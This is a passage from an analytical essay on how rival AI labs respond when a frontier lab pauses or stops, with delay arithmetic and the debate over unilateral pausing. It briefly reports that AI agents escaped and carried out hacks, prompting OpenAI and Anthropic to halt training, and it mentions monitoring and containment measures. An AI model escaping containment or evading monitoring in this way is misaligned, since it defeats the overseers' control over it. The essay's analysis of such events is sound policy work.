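Employees may have influenced the pauses more than rivals did. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' petition for a slower pace within hours of its publication, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the petition. Both companies first stopped work in response to the hacking incidents, so the timing does not fit that explanation well, but the petition could have affected how long they paused and how openly they described the pauses.

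Several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone if the company had not paused. If researchers prefer to work somewhere careful, the fear of losing them can make a lab slow down, contrary to the usual view that labs hurry because they fear losing people to faster rivals. Freedman was giving an opinion, and nobody has published figures on where the departing staff went.

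Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, while OpenAI's best model was delayed, but it must have trained them before it knew how long the delay would last. The Next Web relays a report that Anthropic skipped the UK institute's tests of Mythos 5.1 before release, which could be a sign of haste. But the same report describes a suspicion that the company was falling into line with the Trump administration, and Anthropic has not explained its decision.

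Google had the most to gain from a pause by both of its main competitors, but it was struggling with its own delays and had no model ready to fill the gap. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), a Chinese account of the turmoil at Google, reports that by mid-August the company had postponed Gemini 4 twice and missed its June and July dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Jeff Dean, its former chief scientist, had left with other leading researchers to start a company, and Demis Hassabis had given up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. Gemini 4 came out in the autumn, but Google had been trying to finish it since before the pauses.

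### Four endorsements in one day

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) lists the responses in order in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction at 7 p.m. but added that the details needed work.

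The rivals had agreed to less than the headlines implied. Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic took only the first on its own, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, needed coordination and probably government help. The third needed agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

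The commitment to let in evaluators is the best-documented case of one lab copying another's restraint. Altman called it a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This fits Amodei's account of a race to the top. However, letting in evaluators helps check whether a lab is being careful and does not by itself slow its research.

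Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That was a bigger commitment than a post on social media, but he gave the interview the previous day, before Amodei's essay appeared, so he cannot have been reacting to it.

All four men were under pressure from elsewhere. The US midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to act on AI, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and predicted that if they did not, their statements would turn out to be a bid for favourable regulation.

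OpenAI did stop some training again within two weeks. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the reason was another escape. Altman's promise may have made the decision easier, but a second escape would have forced the company to act anyway.

Chinese labs did not hold back too. Berkowitz found nobody in China who had changed their mind in a similar way. Amodei took this into account in his plan, arguing that companies in democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

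### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei revealed the delay to its next pretraining run. It is the longest interruption to frontier training that a lab has announced with a planned length, and rivals learned of it while it was under way. Lotz reports that they do not know exactly when it will end, because Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and he would extend it if necessary.

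Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security and monitoring, and planned to move more than 100 others, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report whose title quotes a user hoping Google would crush both companies. It had held back the release of some new models until it improved the filters that block misuse, and delayed the full internal use of another. The new 14-day wait before a model can help with capability research is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Presumably a lab that waited three months alone would lose more of its lead than it thinks acceptable.

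Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), the essay proposed limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety improves, and shared standards for increasingly powerful models. OpenAI had prepared much of this before Amodei published his essay, although the two essays read like a proposal and a reply. On 18 November the company had described how it controls models during training and deployment, and on 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that labs agree not to pass certain capability levels until they had better monitoring.

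In its essay, OpenAI proposed rules for everyone, as Amodei had in his, but it did not match Anthropic's delay. No other lab appears to have announced a similar delay in the days that followed. It is too early to conclude much from this. OpenAI had already interrupted its training twice since July, so it may have thought it had done its share. If a rival did decide to slow down, or to use the six weeks to catch up, there would be little sign of it before the new year.

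Influence also ran in the other direction. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had begun to assess the risks of its internal training and deployment in the summer, before he asked the whole industry to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI have each adopted or praised something the other did, so it is hard to say that the leader sets the standard and the others follow.

### Customers

Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges had unsettled some startups that depend on the two labs' models. A startup that builds its product on Claude is at a disadvantage if a competitor builds on a model that improves faster. If many such customers left a lab that held back, their spending would help fund its rivals' research, and *d* would fall.

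No public figures show that customers left. Users who commented on the November essays were hostile, and some accused the companies of making a show of safety for publicity or of trying to keep smaller competitors out. One compared Claude to a toxic girlfriend and praised Neon, a new Google model. But angry commenters are not a representative sample of paying customers. Most customers buy the model that works best today, and delaying a model due in 2027 does not make the current one worse. Nolan thinks the labs have this in mind, and describes them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers move to a more capable product.

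### Copying a pause and easing off

A rival can slow down after another lab holds back because it copies the decision or because it feels less pressure to hurry. A lab that copies usually says so, since it wants credit for being responsible, and it accepts a disadvantage it could have avoided. A lab that eases off has no reason to announce it, so the signs are slightly later releases or staff returning to projects that the lab had cut during the race.

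Copying would have a limited effect on the field's pace if labs copied only the least burdensome measures. The three best candidates are outside evaluators, limited releases and better containment of agents, none of which requires a lab to stop research. But a permanent safeguard can slow a lab more than a short pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If it covered half of a lab's research, the lab would need 10% more chips to do the same research, so a fixed number of chips would do 9% less. In Gan's calibration, the lab's research would then run about 5% slower, losing 17 days of progress a year. Halting all research for two weeks would lose 14 days, and OpenAI halted only part of its research.

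Copying also depends on the other lab staying in business. Amodei concedes that companies will copy a lab that is not in front, though less strongly, and Mowshowitz uses this to argue that Anthropic does not need to lead. A lab that paused for six weeks and fell to second place would keep most of its influence, but one that closed would lose it, because it would no longer compete for the recruits and customers who make other companies care about its practices.

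Anthropic's own delay is the best candidate for a case of reduced pressure. One reader of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn, and suggested that Anthropic had become less worried about Chinese labs catching up because distillation was now harder. On this reading, Anthropic could wait because others had slowed, so *d* was positive. Amodei did not give this as a reason, but that does not rule it out, since an executive would be unlikely to advertise that the race had become easier.

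The slowdown that the racing models predict would be too small to detect in release dates. If a rival worked 10% more slowly during a two-week pause, its next model would be 1.4 days late. During Anthropic's six-week pause, it would lose about four days. Google missed its own dates by weeks in the summer for unrelated reasons. At that rate, a pause would have to last about ten months to put a rival one month behind, and no lab has paused for nearly that long.

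The episodes do count against very large responses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that fear the same disaster and can see each other stop will all stop once the danger is high enough. In September four lab heads publicly agreed that the danger justified going more slowly, and none of them halted. But none had seen another lab stop completely, and each partial pause left doubt about what was still running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it intended only for internal use. To a rival that knows this, a delayed release is poor evidence that Anthropic's research has slowed.

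Labs also choose when to hold back, which biases the record towards small responses from rivals. OpenAI paused just after a serious security failure, when it would have faced criticism for continuing. Anthropic delayed a run when it led most rankings. If Amodei's rule about China is typical, labs pause only for as long as they think their lead allows, so rivals have little to gain from speeding up. A lab that left the field entirely would not be limited in this way, and its exit could have a larger effect, either speeding rivals up or slowing them down.

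Competition law may hide some labs' willingness to slow down. Felstead explains that American courts could treat an agreement between labs to pause as an illegal restriction of output without considering its benefits, whereas a lab that pauses on its own runs little risk. A company that would have matched a rival's pause under a binding agreement might therefore do nothing, and an observer would count it as indifferent. Altman played down this obstacle in September, when he said publicly that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

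Better measurements could show more clearly how rivals respond the next time a lab holds back. Pachocki has suggested that all labs report how well their base models predict unseen text, using a score called log-perplexity, in which lower is better. OpenAI's figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then below 0.8. If Google and xAI regularly published the same score on a shared set of texts, researchers could check whether the labs' rate of improvement changed after Anthropic delayed its run. The score would not capture improvements from reinforcement learning, the part of training that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer.

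## Estimating the delay if a leading lab stopped

The pauses of 2026 were too short to show how rivals would respond if a leading lab left for good, so any estimate of the delay relies on arithmetic and on what informed people expect. Few of them give a figure for *d*, but everyone who argues about whether a lab should stop alone assumes something about it.

### People who expect rivals to carry on

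Favaro and Clark wrote in Anthropic's June essay that a lone pause would mainly change who is in front, which in effect puts *d* close to zero. They added that they expected the company would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

Anthropic has an interest in this view. It was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it made this argument, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, and a pause by everyone would hurt it much less than pausing alone. Zarkesh describes a less obvious interest. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying it does not trust others to lead, so the better its staff think of OpenAI, the harder that speed is to defend. He thinks this encourages the company to stay pessimistic about its competitors. The forecast may still be right, but outsiders should want support for it from people whose jobs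 don't depend on it.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who does not work at a lab, has made the fullest case against stopping alone. In *Against SURA* (2026), he coined the acronym, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view that companies, employees and countries worried about AI must stop whether or not the race goes on without them. He compares two plans. Plan A is a worldwide pause, ideally lasting decades. Plan C is for a world where nobody can arrange one. Companies that care about alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) build up as long a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes superintelligent, they pause together and use the lead for alignment research, with the help of their own very advanced models. They release the result just before a less careful company overtakes them.

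Alexander prefers Plan A and wants people to work on it. But he thinks a careful company that stops today gives up the lead it would need for Plan C. That objection is strongest if *d* is small. If rivals slowed a great deal, stopping early would gain time that the company could not have gained later.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, reaches a similar conclusion from costs. Monitoring models more closely and delaying risky ones are expensive, and he argues that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. He expects that if the leading companies paused, those behind would catch up and the industry would take more risks. His sponsor, the start-up Mechanize, advertised for software engineers at the top of the post, though he says his views are independent. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he has less reason than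 Alexander's opponents to want more time now.

The lead may be too short to allow much safety work, however. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic is following something like Plan C and expects it to have less than a month of lead to use when the time comes. CA23 acknowledges that commercial success gives the company influence over policy, and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

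Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the reasoning itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he says that Plan C amounts to ordinary racing, because in both cases a group decides that it is the good side and must therefore get there first. He wants people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Plan C does badly on this test because, if every lab thought it was the careful one, each would try to widen its lead and would hurry when another advanced. Vitalik also sympathises with open-weight labs in China and elsewhere, which Plan C treats as the competitors to beat. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander repeated that his first choice is a pause by everyone, governments included, and his second a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that those companies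 might fail to agree.

Plan C depends on *d* as much as a lone stop does, though neither man puts numbers on this. Suppose two labs are both 24 months from the brink of superintelligence. The careful one speeds up by 10% and arrives after 21.8 months. If the other lab's pace doesn't change, the careful lab has 2.2 months to spend on alignment. If the other lab responds by working 5% faster, it arrives after 22.9 months. The careful lab's lead shrinks to about one month, and the world has lost more than a month before the less careful lab arrives. So a leader that speeds up its rivals more gains less by racing ahead and would achieve more by leaving the race.

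### People who expect rivals to slow

Amodei's remark that being ahead accelerates the field implies that *d* is above zero for at least some rivals. He still rejects stopping because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These reasons are compatible with an exit slowing OpenAI and Google. The first reason, however, assumes that Chinese developers would slow less than American ones, which is doubtful if tilmanr and Schaeffer are right that Chinese labs get part of their ability from American models.

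Zarkesh's charge that Anthropic sped up the race covers effects that belong in different terms of the estimate. Pushing the frontier belongs in *s*, and only the help to Chinese developers and the pressure on OpenAI and Google belong in *d*. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

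He is a fairly credible critic because he acknowledges that Anthropic has made real sacrifices and says it was "deeply unsettling" to think his own work might have done harm. But OpenAI and Google would keep pressuring each other if Anthropic left.

Alexander's essay also drew a long reply from Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He argues that capabilities work uses up time that everyone needs, and that people who leave the big labs and sound the alarm do change things. He grants what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a worldwide pause probably won't happen and many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. But he doubts that calls to stop damage Plan C much. He says extreme calls might, while he expects reasonable ones to help it on balance, though he is unsure.

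wolajacy, who opposes pausing, predicts the largest slowdown, saying that a pause would probably bring an AI winter. This implies a *d* far above any in the racing models, although the prediction concerns a halt to the whole field.

Guesses in online discussions among people who work on AI safety vary widely. One participant wrote in 2025 that human-level AI might come five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, because everyone else was imitating these three or following dead ends. Another thought that Anthropic shortens the time to powerful AI a little, because several other labs would race anyway, and that the company's founding had mattered more. A third expected a closure to have a large effect on public opinion, because a company that gave up billions of dollars for fear of human extinction would frighten many people, including its rivals' staff.

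That last mechanism is the hardest to rule out with evidence, since no company has ever done such a thing. The resignations and petitions of 2026 put some pressure on the labs, but a closure would be a signal that required a much greater sacrifice than either.

### A pause that can end

Most of these arguments treat stopping as final. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and then at DeepMind, thinks Alexander has attacked the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposes that a frontier lab announce a halt to its large training runs, and perhaps to its smaller capability experiments. The lab would define the halt to suit its own teams and later adapt the definition with other companies and countries. It would move staff to alignment and products without firing them, and would resume training if the others did not pause too.

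If the leading lab stopped training but kept selling, it would leave rivals a smaller gap in the market than if it closed. Staff who moved to product work would also improve what the lab already sells, which might even push rivals to spend chips on their own products instead of research.

Irving does not think it would be easier to get every company to promise "we will stop if the others do". To keep that promise, a company must judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training, and neither could easily tell what the other was still running, which supports his view.

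His own proposal has the same difficulty, though, because the lab must eventually decide whether the others have followed. If OpenAI delayed one run by a month and Google said it was considering a pause, staff who wanted to resume and staff who didn't could both claim the condition had been met. Setting a date in advance would settle the argument, but rivals would then know exactly how long they had to wait.

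The AI Futures Project wants a similar sequence on a larger scale. Lifland says it would be best to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then to try very hard for an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. His group campaigns for slower development but forecasts only modest effects from particular pauses, which is some evidence that it does not exaggerate them.

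### If the labs' work adds up

To turn these views into months, suppose that the field would reach some milestone, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, in 24 months with every lab working. If progress is the sum of what the labs do, losing a fraction *L* of the pace stretches the remaining time:

delay = 24 / (1 − *L*) − 24

If a leader responsible for 30% of the progress stops and the others carry on unchanged, *L* is 0.30 and the milestone comes after 34.3 months instead of 24, a delay of 10.3 months. If the others slow by 10%, *L* is 0.37 and the delay is 14.1 months. If they speed up by 10%, *L* is 0.23 and the delay is 7.2 months.

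The field is delayed by seven months even if rivals speed up, so the claim that stopping would achieve nothing must depend on a different account of how the field advances.

### If only the first lab counts

In the other picture, each lab climbs the same path by itself and keeps most of its methods secret. The milestone arrives when the first lab reaches it. If the leader would get there in 24 months and the runner-up is two months behind, the runner-up gets there in 26. The leader's exit then costs two months, however large the leader was. With a lead of *g* months, the delay is

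delay = (24 + *g*) / (1 − *d*) − 24

where *d* is now the response of the runner-up alone.

| What the remaining labs do | Delay if work adds up (*s* = 0.3) | Delay if only the first lab counts (lead of 2 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow by 10% | 14.1 months | 4.9 months |
| Carry on unchanged | 10.3 months | 2.0 months |
| Speed up by 10% | 7.2 months | 0.4 months *earlier* |

In the last column, a 10% change in the runner-up's pace affects the milestone date more than the loss of the leader does. A 10% slowdown more than doubles the delay, while a 10% speed-up brings the milestone earlier than if the leader had stayed. A speed-up of 8.3% cancels the delay.

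The share *s* does not appear in the formula because the runner-up was going to do nearly all of the leader's work anyway. By the strict definition, which counts only progress that nobody else was about to make, the leader's share is 2 months out of 26, or about 8%. Putting 0.08 into the additive formula gives the same two-month delay. The response acts on all 26 months of the runner-up's work, so a 10% change in that time is 2.6 months, which is more than the two-month lead.

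Both pictures are simplifications. Labs do repeat each other's work, as OpenAI and DeepSeek did with reasoning models. But researchers also move between companies and read one another's papers, so some of the leader's progress reaches the runner-up. When only the first lab counts, *d* includes that help. If the runner-up gets 5% of its speed from the leader's results, it slows by 5% after the leader stops, even if it feels as much pressure as before.

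Adding a third lab changes the result again. Suppose OpenAI is two months behind the departing leader and Google is three months behind. If OpenAI slows by 10%, it would reach the milestone after 28.9 months, but Google, working at its usual pace, would reach it after 27, so the delay is three months instead of 4.9. A long delay therefore requires every lab near the front to slow down, whereas one lab speeding up is enough to bring the milestone forward.

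Uncertainty about how rivals would respond shortens the expected delay, because the delay depends on whichever rival is faster. Suppose that OpenAI and Google are each equally likely to speed up or slow down by 10%, independently of each other. Their average change in speed is zero, but the expected delay is 1.2 months, compared with 2.0 if both were certain to keep their current pace.

In this picture, if the three leading labs all stopped, a delay of five to ten years would also require the fastest remaining lab to slow sharply. That lab would probably be Chinese, and Epoch AI puts Chinese models seven months behind American ones on average. If it kept its pace, the delay would be seven months. For a delay of five years, it would have to slow by 63%, which would mean that nearly two-thirds of its speed had depended on the labs that stopped. For ten years, it would have to slow by 78%.

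If total progress is the sum of the labs' work, by contrast, the guess is unremarkable. If three labs did three-quarters of the work, stopping them would lose six years of progress even if nobody else slowed down. The participant's reason was that the other labs mostly follow. That reason has been weaker since Moonshot released Kimi K3, although nobody knows how much of that model's ability came from American models.

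### Ranges for *s*, *d* and the lead

The evidence gives rough ranges for the inputs. These are judgements, and someone who weighs the evidence differently could reasonably move any of them.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | What supports the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's own share (*s*) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Three labs are nearly level, and several more do useful work. Rivals matched o1 and Claude Code within months, so others would soon have done much of what the leader did. |
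| Rival response (*d*) | −0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 | The pay-as-you-go patent race and the Montreal experiment give up to about 0.1, the drug data about 0.02, and the pay-up-front race about −0.1. |
| Lead | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 expects less than a month. The lag behind o1 was about four. |

The middle value of *d* is slightly positive because most of the extra investment freed by an exit would arrive late in a 24-month period. The low end allows for a rival that hires the leader's researchers, rents its chips and wins its customers within the first year.

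With the middle values, the delay is 6.9 months if the labs' work adds up and 2.8 months if only the first lab counts. The next table shows the delay when one input changes and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input changed | Delay if work adds up (months) | Delay if only the first lab counts (months) |
|---|---|---|
| *s* from 0.1 to 0.3 | 3.5 to 11.3 | no effect |
| *d* from −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.3 to 9.3 | −0.4 to 4.9 |
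| Lead from 1 to 4 months | no effect | 1.8 to 4.9 |
| Milestone from 12 to 36 months away | 3.5 to 10.4 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

If the labs' work adds up, the estimated delay depends most on the leader's own share, which changes it by nearly eight months across its range. If only the first lab counts, the delay depends most on how rivals respond, the only input that can eliminate it. With all inputs at their extremes, the estimates run from almost no delay to 14 months in the first case, and from a 1.3-month speedup to a seven-month delay in the second.

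The choice between the two columns depends mostly on how much of the leader's work others would have done anyway, which is what *s* is meant to measure. Researchers could estimate this by checking how often two labs reached the same method independently. Until this is settled, a better estimate of *d* would help little. If labs turn out to mostly repeat each other's work, measuring *d* would matter most.

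The additive estimate depends heavily on how far off the milestone is, while the estimate based on the leader's lead barely does. A leader that stops 12 months before the milestone removes half as much work as one that stops 24 months before it, but its lead over the runner-up is the same in both cases. People who expect powerful AI very soon should therefore expect a shorter delay from the leader's exit if they think the labs' work adds up.

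### Six weeks, three months or for good

A short pause differs from a permanent exit in more than the size of the delay. If a leader responsible for 20% of the field's progress stopped all its capability work for six weeks (42 days), the field would lose about eight days, assuming the labs' contributions are additive. Rivals that slowed by 3% during the pause would add another day.

If only the first lab to reach a milestone counts, and a leader with a two-month lead stops for six weeks, it still gets there first, but six weeks late and with about 19 days of its lead left. That is about 70% of the delay the lab would cause by leaving for good, provided its rivals did not respond. Extending the halt beyond two months adds no further delay unless rivals slow down, because the runner-up would then reach the milestone first.

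The value of a permanent exit depends heavily on *d*, but the value of a short pause depends on it very little, because the runner-up does not set the date in that case. A 10% slowdown delays the runner-up by a few days over six weeks but by almost three months over two years.

The delay Anthropic announced in November is much milder than a six-week halt. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no specific safety or security incident prompted the delay, so the announcement did not alert rivals to a danger they might share. A run that begins in January can also use methods the company's researchers discover in December, which is one reason the AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay is so small.

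Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees from capability work to safety may set the company back more than the delayed run, if the transfer lasts. If it slowed Anthropic's capability research by 5% for a year, the company would lose 18 days of progress. The field would lose about four days, if its progress is the sum of the labs' work and Anthropic's share is 0.2.

Irving's conditional pause lies between these cases. A leader with a two-month lead that paused for three months would delay the milestone by two months and resume a month behind. It would pause in the hope that others joined. If all the leading American labs did, they could pause for about seven months before Chinese developers caught up, assuming that the average lag held and the Chinese labs kept their pace. If the chance of all the leading American labs joining is 10%, the expected delay rises from 2.0 to 2.5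 months, and if it is 50%, to 4.5 months.

Nobody has a good estimate of this chance, but it seems low, since the four endorsements in September led to no full halt. The attempt would also use up the lead that Alexander wants to save. He argues that two months of alignment research with help from nearly superintelligent models would achieve more than two months now. An even chance of a seven-month pause might still justify losing the lead, but a 10% chance probably would not.

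### When AI does much of the research

These calculations assume steady progress, but AI increasingly speeds up AI research. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

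If the pace is rising, the delay depends on what is raising it. Suppose the field's speed doubles every year, the field would still reach the milestone in 24 months with the leader, and the leader's exit cuts the field's speed by 30% at every stage.

If the growth comes from chips, which arrive on schedule whatever the labs have discovered, the field reaches the milestone after 28.8 months. The delay is 4.8 months, less than half the 10.3 months at a steady pace, because the remaining labs soon work faster than the whole field did when the leader stopped.

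Alternatively, AI itself may cause the growth, so the field speeds up only when it has built a better model. Every stage then takes 43% longer, including the stages that speed up later ones, so the delay is again 10.3 months, the same as at a steady pace. Real progress depends on both causes, which would put the delay somewhere between the two figures.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have a similar pattern. Lifland's group considered a rule that would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve the next one. It estimates that applying the rule to every lab from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delays would be about two and four weeks. In both cases the later milestone is delayed about twice as long as the earlier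 one, because the waits accumulate from one model to the next. The delay from a lab's exit would accumulate in the same way if rivals had been learning from each of its models.

Faster progress also makes a short lead more valuable. If the pace doubles every year, the field will be moving four times as fast in 24 months as it is now, and a two-month lead will then equal eight months of work at today's speed. This supports Alexander's view that a lead is worth more later. It also means that a difference of a few months could decide who controls the most powerful systems, even if it barely changes when they arrive.

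Automation could also make it easier for rivals to fill the gap. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. If AI made 80% of a lab's work ten times faster and the rest no faster, the lab would go only 3.6 times as fast, and the remaining human work would take up most of its time. While people are the bottleneck, a rival gains most by hiring the departed lab's researchers. Once AI can design its own successors, Favaro and Clark expect the pace to depend on the available computing power. The delay would then depend mainly on who gets the departed lab's chips.

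Suppose the leader has 30 of the field's 100 research chips and its two rivals have 35 each. The leader stops, and the rivals rent all 30 of its chips and split them equally. Each rival then has 43% more chips, and in Gan's calibration its research runs about 20% faster. If only the first lab to reach the milestone counts and the runner-up was two months behind, the milestone arrives 2.2 months earlier than if the leader had stayed. If half of the rented chips go to serving the leader's former customers, each rival speeds up by about 10%, and the milestone arrives 0.4 months earlier.

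Rivals would not get the leader's chips at once, because the leader has contracts for them and its suppliers would need time to find new customers. But an exit would most plausibly backfire by freeing those chips for rivals, and the leader has some control over that. If it closed and let its contracts go, rivals would get the resource they most need. It could prevent this by keeping the chips and using them for alignment research and for serving existing customers, roughly as Irving proposes for staff, but it would have to go on paying for them while its models fell behind and its revenue shrank.
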